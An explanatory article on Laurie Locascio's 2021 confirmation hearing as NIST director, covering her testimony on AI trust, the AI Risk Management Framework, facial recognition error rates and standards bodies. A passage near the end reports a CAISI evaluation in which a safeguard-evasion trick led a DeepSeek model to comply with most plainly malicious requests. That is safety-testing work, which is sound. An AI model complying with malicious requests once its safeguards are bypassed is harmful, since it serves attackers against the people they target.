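# Laurie Locascio's 2021 confirmation hearing as NIST director and her testimony on AI standards

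## The nomination, the hearing and the surviving record

Laurie Locascio is an American bioengineer who became director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, in April 2022. On 20 October 2021, as President Joe Biden's nominee, she testified before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which questions NIST nominees and recommends to the full Senate whether to confirm them. Congress had by then told NIST to develop an AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and a pending bill would have given the agency a large part in rebuilding American semiconductor manufacturing. Senators asked her about both, mostly in writing.

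### What NIST does

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and runs laboratories in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. Its main work is metrology, the study of how to measure things reliably so that people can compare results from different places. Weight and time are the classic cases. A kilogram in a pharmacy matches a kilogram in a factory because people defined the unit, built instruments to reproduce it and worked out how much error each step adds, down to the scale on the counter. Newer technologies can be harder to measure because people may not yet agree on what to measure, as with software security.

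Much of this work produces standards. A voluntary standard is an agreed specification or method that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. NIST writes some itself and helps outside bodies write others. It is a non-regulatory agency with no general power to give companies orders or fine them, so it leaves enforcement to other authorities. Its standards can still matter a good deal to a company. For example, NIST and a Canadian agency validate encryption products, and federal agencies use the results when they buy equipment, so a vendor that skips validation may lose the government as a customer. For voting machines, NIST provides technical support, and the Election Assistance Commission, a separate federal body, approves the guidelines.

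The usual argument for working this way is that companies hold much of the knowledge a good standard needs, and have less reason to withhold it from an agency that cannot penalise them. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee in 2021, called voluntary standards "the essence of bringing people together" at a later hearing (Cantwell, 2026, *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement*). But companies can decline, so a good part of what Locascio promised in 2021 was persuasion through outreach, partnerships and help with adoption.

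The head of NIST is both director of the institute and under secretary of commerce for standards and technology. The directorship dates from 1901, when Congress founded the agency as the National Bureau of Standards. Congress created the under secretary title in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 and attached it to the directorship, which raised the post's rank within the department. This is why insideHPC's *Laurie Locascio Sworn in as NIST Director* (2022) lists Locascio as the fourth under secretary and the 17th director.

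### Nomination and confirmation

Locascio had spent three decades at NIST, first in bioengineering research and later in management. In *Executive Session and Nominations Hearing*, the opening remarks published by her office, Cantwell (2021) mentioned Locascio's time as head of NIST's biochemical science division and her later job as vice president for research at the University of Maryland, in charge of a billion-dollar research organisation. Locascio had also worked on the master plan for renovating NIST's buildings, 58 percent of which were by then in poor to critical condition.

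Biden nominated Locascio in July 2021. The committee heard her in October alongside Max Vekich, nominated to the Federal Maritime Commission, and Christopher Coes, nominated to the Department of Transportation. It approved all three on 17 November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2023). Senators from both parties supported her. Ben Cardin, a Democratic senator from Maryland, introduced her. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the committee's senior Republican, praised her "impressive credentials and decades of experience at NIST" before the vote, as Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Commerce approves Locascio for NIST director* reported.

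The nomination then lapsed. Under Senate rules, a nomination still pending at the end of the yearly session goes back to the President unless every senator agrees to carry it over. On 18 December 2021 the Senate agreed to carry over its pending nominations with more than a hundred exceptions, and the list of exceptions in the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (2021) includes Locascio. A senator may therefore have objected to her. But the order contains no reasons or objector's name, and the list also includes Vekich, Coes and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, so it is poor evidence of opposition to Locascio in particular.

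Biden resubmitted the nomination in January 2022, and the committee approved it again on 3 March. The committee's record marks tie votes for three other nominees that day, but not for Locascio. On 7 April Senator Chris Murphy asked the Senate to vote on five nominees, including Locascio, at once and without debate. The Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2022) shows that nobody objected and the Senate confirmed all five. It was a voice vote, so there is no tally. Nextgov's *Senate confirms NIST leader* (2022) incorrectly dates the confirmation to 8 April. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, welcomed a "long-awaited confirmation" in the committee Democrats' statement, *Chairwoman Johnson Congratulates Locascio on Senate Confirmation to Lead NIST* (2022). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo swore Locascio in on 19 April. James Olthoff had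 been NIST's acting head for the nine months between her nomination and confirmation.

### Three kinds of testimony

A nominee testifies in three ways, which are not equally good evidence of what she thinks. She chooses the subjects of her prepared statement. She answers oral questions on the spot, in the few minutes each senator has. She also answers written "questions for the record", which senators send in around the hearing. The written answers cover far more ground than the hearing itself, but she can take time and advice over every sentence.

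Locascio's full prepared statement survives, as do her written answers, which are in two files. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record from Chair Maria Cantwell to Dr. Locascio* (2021), despite its title, contains questions from five Democrats, and the committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021) contains questions from five Republicans.

The records of Locascio's oral answers are more scattered. The Government Publishing Office published the official volume of the hearing, S. Hrg. 117-780, in 2023. It runs to 127 pages and covers all three nominees, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination to the Federal Maritime Commission, Department of Transportation* (2023). Such volumes normally print the full spoken exchange and the nominee's biographical questionnaire. Cantwell's office published a transcript much sooner, but only of Cantwell's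 own exchanges, which include only two questions to Locascio. The trade outlet MeriTalk quoted a few more of her replies, on the security of internet-connected devices, the shortage of cybersecurity workers and trust in AI. None of these sources suggests a difficult hearing. The Navy League's *Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation Executive Session and Nominations Hearing* (2021), a short summary by an outside group, describes the nominees' responses as "predominantly agreeable".

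### The prepared statement

*Statement of Laurie E. Locascio, Ph.D* (Locascio, 2021), in which she could choose her own subjects, mentions AI only once. She listed it last, after bioscience and quantum computing, among the areas where NIST's measurement science advances discovery. She did not mention the framework, semiconductors or the CHIPS legislation.

She argued that measurement drives science. She wrote that medicine had moved at unprecedented speed during the pandemic because biology and biomanufacturing had advanced so quickly in recent years, and that science speeds up when people build better measurement tools. She compared NIST's laboratories to Bell Labs, which she called the telecom industry's "innovation engine" in the last century. She also tied NIST's standards to trade, since buyers and sellers around the world trust them.

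About a quarter of the text, and the most personal part, concerns manufacturing. Locascio grew up in a small Appalachian town that lost its factories in the 1980s and never properly recovered. She wanted manufacturing back in places like it, and named two NIST programmes that could help. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has centres in every state that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. Manufacturing USA is a network of research institutes that NIST supports with the Departments of Defense and Energy. The rest is about NIST's staff and being a woman in science when, as she put it, female leaders were not well accepted.

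Locascio's opening statement does not mention AI, but that is weak evidence of indifference. Opening statements are short and ceremonial, and hers is about 740 words long, including an introduction of her three sons. Still, she mentioned manufacturing but left out the framework.

### What senators asked in writing

The written questions are a better guide to what the committee cared about. Democrats asked 15 of the 33 questions and Republicans asked 18. Each numbered question is counted once, under its main subject.

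| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, including its workforce and the validation of encryption products | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Manufacturing, supply chains, skills and trade | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| AI and algorithms | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Semiconductors | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Women and diversity in science | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Facial recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight other subjects, one question each | 1 | 7 | 8 |
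| **Total** | **15** | **18** | **33** |

The eight single questions range from voting systems and quantum research to the collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida, which NIST was investigating.

Only three of the 33 questions were directly about AI, and they came from two senators, Wicker and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A broader count would reach five by including the question on facial recognition and perhaps one from Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, about Chinese influence in standards bodies. Scott did not mention AI, but Locascio did in her reply. The hearing took place 13 months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI was one of many areas NIST covered. AI was more prominent, at least in the press, when the committee questioned a later nominee, Arvind Raman, in March 2026. Nextgov's report on that hearing was titled *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting,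 manufacturing* (2026).

Locascio's written answers need some care as evidence because she reused text and her promises vary in strength. She gave Kyrsten Sinema, then an Arizona Democrat, and Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, the same paragraph on Manufacturing USA almost word for word. On some points she wrote "I commit", but on others, such as a bill about composite materials in roads and bridges, she would only "look forward to discussing" the matter. When Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether protectionist policies make businesses resilient, she replied that solutions should be "grounded in data" without answering yes or no.

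Her cybersecurity answers, the largest group, show the same range. At the hearing, Cantwell asked about a shortfall of more than 400,000 cybersecurity workers and about a training programme missing from the President's budget request. Locascio agreed to work on the shortfall without naming the programme. In writing, she was more specific about NIST's own difficulties. An executive order after the SolarWinds hack and a presidential memorandum after the Colonial Pipeline attack had both given the agency new assignments. It had to carry these out while continuing the research that leads to future standards, and she wrote, "We must not get behind."

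Wicker pressed her on the backlog in validating encryption products. Vendors have to patch their products often to keep up with attackers, but a patched version may lose its validated status until someone checks it again, so the validated version can be less secure. Locascio promised a quick review to find the cause of the backlog and committed to resolving the conflict over patches, but gave no method or date for either.

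On privacy, Locascio pointed Cantwell and Klobuchar to the NIST Privacy Framework, voluntary guidance that the agency released in January 2020 and modelled on its earlier cybersecurity guidance. She told Klobuchar that she would promote its adoption and look for gaps in it. When Klobuchar asked how algorithms bear on data privacy, Locascio answered that developers need reliable data to train reliable AI, and that protecting the people behind the data is of the "utmost importance" in getting access to it. She added that at Maryland she managed the programme that protects research participants. The law requires those safeguards, unlike the ones in the Privacy Framework.

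## What she said about trust in AI and the risk framework

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework, partly to make AI more trustworthy, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that the act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. In one of his written questions, Wicker said NIST was to work with the public and private sectors on a framework "to assist design, deployment, use, and evaluation of AI technologies."

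NIST had begun work on the framework in July 2021, according to FedScoop's *NIST targeting early 2023 launch of new AI risk management framework* (2022). Its first step was a request for information, a formal call for public comments. By October it had the comments and expected to finish by 2023. The first of three public workshops ran from 19 to 21 October, and Locascio testified on the middle day. NIST had not yet published a draft when senators asked her about the framework.

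### Her argument about trust

At the hearing, Locascio said that AI was already "in everything that we do". MeriTalk quoted her as adding, "The industry can't progress forward anymore unless we develop trust in AI". She also said that consumers using a product with AI in it should be able to believe that it is working properly.

Locascio made the same argument in almost identical words in her written answers to Wicker and Klobuchar. She wrote that broader adoption of AI, in fields from banking to medicine, requires confidence that it is secure, explainable and unbiased. In both answers, she presented the framework as a way to build that confidence and said she looked forward to strengthening NIST's role.

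The clearest difference is geographical. She told Wicker that NIST was developing the framework with stakeholders "from across the U.S." and told Klobuchar that they came "from across the world". Wicker had asked about the future of AI in the United States, so whoever drafted the answer may have matched his wording. A political adjustment for a Republican reader seems less likely, because Wicker asked in the same question how NIST should work with European governments and so evidently had no objection to foreign involvement. The answer to Klobuchar is closer to what NIST did. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI, told the House in October 2023 that international organisations had contributed to the framework (Tabassi, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*).

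Staff may have written the shared text, but she made the same connection between trust and progress in her oral answer.

The link between public trust and the spread of AI is weaker than she made it sound. If AI was already in everything by 2021, it had spread without first gaining the public's trust. Klobuchar's examples suggest why. She wrote that algorithms decide which apartments people may rent and which jobs they get interviews for. The landlord or employer has to trust the software enough to buy it, but the applicant's trust hardly matters to the sale, and the applicant may never learn that the software was used. Consumer products have not depended on established public trust either. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT when NIST published the framework, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot.

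A bank or hospital may have to answer to regulators and courts for its mistakes, so it has reason to hold back until someone can show that a system is secure and explain what it does. This narrower claim is easier to defend than her remark that the industry could not progress, and the written answers, which are about "broader adoption and acceptance", come closer to it.

Neither version distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, and a fluent explanation may raise their confidence without improving the system. NIST's guidance can help an organisation build a more trustworthy system, but whether the public trusts it depends partly on whether anyone outside the organisation can see the improvement.

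### Accountability and privacy

Klobuchar had asked how Locascio would lead NIST in developing standards that make AI "transparent and accountable to consumers", a more specific goal than trust.

Locascio mostly did not answer. Explainability is part of transparency, but an explanation that satisfies an engineer is of little use to a rejected tenant who never receives it. On accountability, she promised that NIST's experts would raise the issue in standards bodies and with foreign governments. She did not say what companies should tell consumers, how a consumer might challenge a decision, or who should be held responsible for a wrong one. NIST cannot compel companies to do any of this, but she could have proposed a voluntary standard, for example for the notices sent to rejected applicants.

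Her reply to Klobuchar's second question, on algorithms and data privacy, was more direct but covered only half of the subject. She treated privacy as a condition of getting good training data and did not mention that an algorithm in use can infer things about a person that the person never disclosed. NIST did pursue the part she described, co-sponsoring an American and British competition for technologies that use data without exposing the people in it. The competition had a prize pool of $1.6 million. The organisers announced it in December 2021 and presented the winners in March 2023.

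### From concept paper to version 1.0

NIST published a concept paper for the framework in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August 2022, and took public comments on each. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST says on its resource site that the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government (NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*).

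Little of the design can be Locascio's, because she took office on 19 April 2022, after the concept paper and the first draft. NIST's (2022) reading list for the March workshop includes a session on Govern, one of the framework's four main parts, so at least that part of the structure was in place before she arrived. Tabassi was then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and was already leading the programme, according to her testimony to a House subcommittee that September (Tabassi (2022), in *Trustworthy AI*). She also testified that the framework was on track for January.

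Locascio was director when NIST released the second draft, held the last workshop and published the final text. She can fairly share credit for delivering the framework on the schedule NIST had given before she was confirmed. The ideas came from Tabassi's team and the many people who commented.

### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first explains AI risks and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The second, called the Core, groups the practical work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size in any sector.

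Locascio's three properties all appear among the seven characteristics, and some of her other remarks touch on the rest.

| Characteristic in version 1.0 | Rough meaning | Locascio on AI in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its job and keeps doing it | "functioning properly", in her oral answer |
| Safe | It does not endanger people, property or the environment | Not mentioned |
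| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from failures | "secure" |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system, and someone answers for its results | Only when repeating the terms of Klobuchar's question |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its output means | "explainable" |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects personal information | In her reply on data privacy |
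| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not treat people unjustly, and its operators look for bias and reduce it | "unbiased" |

The last row matters most, because "unbiased" is a much stronger word than the one NIST chose. In her 2023 testimony, Tabassi described three kinds of bias. Computational bias comes from data and algorithms, systemic bias from institutions and the wider society, and human bias from the people who interpret a system's output. A company could correct its data and still have systemic and human bias. Tabassi added that people in different cultures disagree about what is fair. An organisation can show that it has reduced a harmful bias but would struggle to show that a system has none.

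### The four functions applied to tenant screening

Klobuchar's first example, software that decides who may rent an apartment, shows how the functions work together. In this illustration, whose details are invented, a company with 5,000 apartments buys a tool that scores applicants by how likely they are to pay rent on time.

Govern covers the organisation's rules and responsibilities and applies at every stage. The company makes one manager responsible for the tool, trains its letting staff to question a score, and decides in advance who may stop using the tool and on what grounds. Its contract requires the vendor to hand over test results.

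Map means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The company learns that the scores draw on credit histories and court records of eviction cases. A record may belong to someone else with a similar name, and a case the tenant won may still lower the score. Staff also check what the law on housing discrimination requires.

Measure means testing for those risks. The company runs the tool on past tenants who paid on time and finds that it would have rejected 5 in 100 of them in one group and 12 in 100 in another. The test is imperfect because past tenants had all passed an earlier screening, and the company doesn't know whether the people it turned away would have paid on time. It may also need to hold sensitive information about applicants to compare groups, so testing for fairness can conflict with protecting privacy.

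Manage means acting on the results. The company tells the vendor to ignore eviction cases that tenants won and has a person review borderline scores. It gives rejected applicants the main reasons and a way to correct mistakes. If the gap between the groups remains, it may drop the tool. Otherwise it keeps testing, because the applicants and the data will change.

NIST does not set a maximum error rate. A company could go through all four functions, decide that 12 errors in 100 is acceptable, and carry on. A rejected applicant cannot use the framework to demand an explanation. The accountability to consumers that Klobuchar asked about would have to come from the company's own choices or from the law.

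### Adoption and criticism

The evidence on adoption comes mostly from NIST. Tabassi told the House in 2023 that the framework had been "exceptionally well-received" and that organisations in the United States and abroad were adopting it or incorporating it into their own practices, but she gave no figures in that passage. NIST also collects examples of use on its website, and about 1,000 people joined a working group it set up in June 2023 to adapt the framework to generative AI, which produces text and images. This is evidence of interest, but not of how many companies changed a product. "Adoption" could mean anything from a reference in a policy document to the months of testing in the tenant example.

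NIST has kept building on the framework, mainly through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or setting. It released the generative AI profile in July 2024, while Locascio was director. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

The main political criticism concerns the framework's content. The Trump administration told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The affected passages probably include the discussion of sustainability and risks to the planet in the summary of version 1.0. Cutting such passages would leave the framework's four functions intact.

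Fairness is the harder case, because officials could treat all of it as a matter of diversity policy. But testing whether a tool wrongly rejects reliable tenants from one group more often than those from other groups also shows how well the tool works. Wicker seems to have seen bias testing this way in 2021. In his question on facial recognition, he listed "anti-bias capability" beside accuracy among the things NIST's research was meant to improve.

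The tone had changed by 5 March 2026, when the committee questioned Arvind Raman, President Trump's nominee to lead NIST. Zhang (2026) reports in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chaired the committee, said NIST had been "diverted from its objective, science-based mission" under Biden when it put out the framework. Raman agreed when Cruz asked him to commit to keeping NIST from promoting "divisive left-wing ideology", even in the name of safety or "increasing trust in technology", which was the purpose Locascio had given for the framework.

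Nineteen days before Biden took office, Congress ordered NIST to write a framework, so Cruz's objection can apply to what NIST wrote but not to its decision to write one.

Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, defended the method. She said that people hear the word "standards" and think of regulation, when NIST runs a voluntary process that makes the country more competitive. Raman told her that he would "proudly play" the role of bringing industry and government together on a common AI standard, Nextgov reported. The nominee and both senators wanted NIST to work on AI standards. Their disagreement in 2026 was about which risks belong in its guidance, a narrower dispute than Cruz's language suggests.

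### The revision and the change of name

NIST was still revising the framework in the summer of 2026, according to notices on its websites in June and August. On 30 September its AI topic page still used the name "AI Risk Management Framework", although NIST had retitled the page itself (NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017)). Version 1.0 therefore appears to be current in December 2026, under the same name, unless NIST has released a new version since those notices.

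The new page title follows from an executive order. On 29 September 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He gave accuracy as the reason, saying on 4 December, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Some agencies were still writing "AI" then.

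Trump's order uses "super intelligence" for the same technology as AI, although elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*, a note for a privacy professionals' association. A tenant-screening tool that counted as AI in August therefore counts as super intelligence in NIST's newer documents. Agencies must use the new term in reports, websites and other official documents, but they need not rewrite old ones. The 2020 act still refers to AI, because a President cannot amend a statute by order. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose new wording for the law.

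NIST adopted the new vocabulary quickly and sometimes applied it to earlier events. On 2 November it described a workshop held in May, four months before the order, as being about "SI incident management" (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). Its AI testing centre, CAISI, had become "CAISSI" by 24 November, when it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

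In 2023 Tabassi cited a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems as "NIST AI 100-2". On 9 November NIST (2026) opened for comment a new draft with nearly the same title, which it called an SI report and numbered SP 2400-102. A revised framework would probably carry the new term too, since it would be a new document. NIST can leave version 1.0 as it is because the order exempts existing documents.

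## Measuring AI systems and setting international standards

An organisation that follows the framework has to test its AI system for risks, so it needs tests that work. Locascio had argued in her prepared statement that "more sensitive and reliable measurements" speed up science.

### What better measurement would do for AI

To tell whether a change has improved a system, developers need measurements that are sensitive enough to pick up small differences and reliable enough to give about the same result when repeated. Suppose one version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the next answers 84. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. With 10,000 questions and the same percentages, chance would almost never produce such a gap. A team with the larger test can keep the changes that work and drop the others sooner.

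Her argument applies fairly well to AI, but developers tend to improve what they can score. If they have a good test for accuracy but none for explainability, accuracy will probably improve faster.

In her written answers, Locascio said she wanted AI to be secure, explainable and unbiased, but she did not say how to measure those properties. This omission matters because without an agreed test, nobody can disprove a company's claim that its product is explainable. Measurement was also the part of the subject closest to NIST's work.

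### Facial recognition and its error rates

Wicker asked about facial recognition, an AI technology that NIST already knew how to measure. In the Face Recognition Vendor Test, companies submitted algorithms and NIST ran them on its own collections of photographs.

The simplest task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The algorithm gives each pair a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Two kinds of error are possible. In a false match, the system accepts photographs of two different people as one person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person. The rates are:

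$$\text{False match rate} = \frac{\text{different-person pairs accepted as matches}}{\text{all different-person pairs compared}}$$

$$\text{False non-match rate} = \frac{\text{same-person pairs rejected}}{\text{all same-person pairs compared}}$$

Take an invented test with 100,000 different-person pairs and 1,000 same-person pairs.

| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
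|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.01% | 30 | 3% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a single figure for "accuracy" is not much use. The right balance depends on how the system is used. At a border gate, a false match may let an impostor through, while a false non-match delays an honest traveller. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Even a low false match rate can produce many errors in a large search. If police compare one photograph with a million others at a false match rate of 0.01 percent, they can expect about 100 false matches.

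An overall false match rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose half of the 100,000 different-person pairs come from group A and half from group B, and that of the ten false matches at the higher threshold, one is in group A and nine are in group B. The overall rate is 0.01 percent, but the rate for group B is 0.018 percent, nine times the 0.002 percent rate for group A.

In December 2019, NIST scientists Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by less than a factor of three. Some algorithms developed in Asia lacked the large gap between Asian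 and white faces, which suggests that the gap may depend on the photographs developers use for training.

Two years later, Wicker wrote to Locascio and pointed out that NIST might need more money to test newer systems, such as those that run in the cloud or recognise people by more than their faces. He asked how she would keep enough testing capacity "in light of resource constraints", and how NIST should align its tests with the needs of companies and other agencies.

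Locascio did not answer the question about capacity. Most of her reply, in the Senate Commerce Committee's file of Republican questions, describes NIST's work since the 1960s in biometrics, the identification of people by physical or behavioural traits. She promised to seek "strong collaborations" with agencies and companies, which partly answers the second question. She did not say which tests she would protect if money ran short, or whether companies should pay for them. She also left out the 2019 findings, NIST's best example of what measuring bias involves, although Wicker had mentioned bias.

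NIST has since split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation tests how well systems match faces, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation tests other tasks, such as estimating demographic traits. A police force choosing between two products can use the results only if NIST publishes them. At Raman's hearing in March 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him to commit to continuing the tests and keeping the results fully public. Raman replied that he did not know the status of "that particular tool" and would make sure NIST kept its lead in measuring AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*. Markey said he was disappointed.

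### Why "explainable" has no unit

The facial recognition tests work because the testers know whether each pair of photographs shows the same person. They can therefore count mistakes, and another laboratory with the same photographs should get the same count.

An AI system's decision has no single correct explanation. A screening tool might reject a tenant after weighing 200 pieces of information. "You paid rent late twice" is easy to understand but may leave out most of what affected the score. A list of all 200 weights could be complete and still mean nothing to the tenant, though an engineer looking for a fault might want it.

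Researchers can measure some qualities of an AI system's explanations. They can ask people to read an explanation and then predict how the system will treat a new case. They can also remove the information that the explanation names as important and see whether the output changes. The first test measures understanding and the second measures accuracy. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, and there is no agreed way to combine the two into one score. In a September 2021 report on explainable AI, NIST scientists said explanations should be both meaningful to their audience and accurate about the system, but they gave no common scale for either.

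Locascio's other two properties fall in between. Testers can count how many of a fixed set of attacks succeed against a system, but a new attack may make the figure obsolete. They can also compare error rates between groups, as NIST did with face recognition, but people first have to decide which errors and groups matter.

### China and the standards bodies

Once people agree on a measure, someone has to write it into a standard, and international bodies do much of that work for AI. Rick Scott asked Locascio what she would do to combat "Communist China's growing aggression" in trying to influence these bodies. She called standards "a key battleground" in the competition for technological leadership and wrote that Chinese companies, backed by their government, had greatly increased their participation. She added that China was aggressively seeking leadership roles, particularly in advanced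 communications and AI.

She added, without being asked by Scott, that "participation is not an indicator of influence" over the technical outcome. The way these bodies work supports her point. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each member country has one vote on a draft standard, so a country gains no votes by sending fifty engineers instead of five. It does gain more people who can write drafts and chair committees, which may be why she singled out leadership roles.

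Locascio's remedy was more American participation, along with closer research cooperation with allies. Participation doesn't guarantee much influence, but a country can hardly influence the drafting without it. She also wanted the American approach to rest on transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, which all concern how people write a standard. In 2026, Raman put more weight on the result, telling senators that if the United States leads, global standards "will reflect American values". Other countries may find Locascio's emphasis on process easier to accept.

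While Locascio was director, NIST published a draft plan for American work on AI standards in April 2024 and a final version that July. But money was short, and the agency had fallen behind on its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. NIST (2024) told the House science committee in writing that, to pay for extra help with the database, it had cut back on travel to some standards meetings and on taking part in them. The cut was in its cybersecurity programme and may not have affected the AI experts, but it went against the "robust" participation she had promised Scott.

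Locascio left NIST on 28 December 2024 for the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), according to NIST (2025), and became its president and chief executive in January 2025. ANSI is a private non-profit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States and represents the country in ISO. It also provides the secretariat for the main international committee on AI standards. Locascio is now responsible for getting Americans to take part in that work.

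### The promise about Europe

In written answers for the Senate Commerce Committee, Locascio told Senators Wicker and Klobuchar that talks with the EU and "other like-minded" governments were already under way. She committed to supporting the secretary of commerce in those talks and to having NIST's AI experts "at the table" in standards bodies and meetings between governments.

She probably meant the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials that had first met three weeks before the hearing. In December 2022 the council published a joint plan on trustworthy AI and risk management, which covered shared terms, international standards and ways to track risks. In May 2023 it published a list of 65 AI terms. The list was modest but useful, because American and European testers cannot compare results on "bias" if they mean different things by the word.

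The cooperation did not lead to common rules. The EU adopted its binding AI Act in 2024, while NIST's framework remained voluntary. Locascio had promised to take part in discussions and send experts, which was easier than bringing the two systems together would have been.

### The AI Safety Institute and the May 2024 hearing

Nobody at the 2021 hearing asked Locascio about testing the most powerful AI models, but two years later it was among her most prominent duties. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST a long list of AI tasks. Two days later, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024. In slides from that June, NIST (2024) said the institute's mission was to "advance the science of AI safety" and get people to use that science.

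On 22 May 2024 Locascio defended NIST's budget request before the House science committee. Locascio (2024), in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, repeated her 2021 argument about trust: "If new technologies are not trusted, they are not adopted." She said that NIST was working with more than 200 AI companies, researchers and civil society members, and asked for $50 million for AI. In later written answers, NIST divided this into $40.1 million for its AI Safety Institute and $9.9 million for its laboratories. With more money, the institute would turn its trial of testing models before release into a dependable system covering dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

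FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024) reports that Locascio told the committee the institute was then spending $6 million. She said NIST was on track to meet the deadlines in Biden's order, but writing guidelines and evaluating models would be "very, very tough" without more money.

Congress, however, had cut NIST's research funding for 2024 from $890 million to $857 million, and NIST planned to move up to $10 million of that to the institute (Szakal, 2024, *NIST Budget Update*). *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reported that the agency froze hiring, took fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes. Some of the researchers it let go had worked on standards for electric vehicles and clinical tests, Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024)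 reported. House Republicans were proposing a further 6 percent cut. When Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether that would mean losing staff, Locascio said NIST would have to consider it.

Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, praised the open way NIST had written the framework. But in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2024) worried that new AI duties would take attention from NIST's core work. His concern has some support, since the institute's money came out of a shrinking research budget. Most of the damage, though, came from the $33 million cut, more than three times the largest amount NIST planned to move.

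Wicker had raised the same problem in 2021, when he asked how NIST could keep up its testing with limited resources. By 2024 Locascio was giving figures. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, questioned the institute's priorities, fearing that it would study threats to human existence and neglect harms people were already suffering. Locascio replied that it would focus on "safety science" and on testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, without settling which harms would come first.

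In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The companies took part voluntarily, so the institute could test only what they agreed to share.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

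President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI kept testing models, and in autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Like a false match rate, this figure is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, though it depends on which requests and which trick the testers choose.

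The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Raman, by then head of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, the House science committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Committee approval is an early step, but a law would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre.

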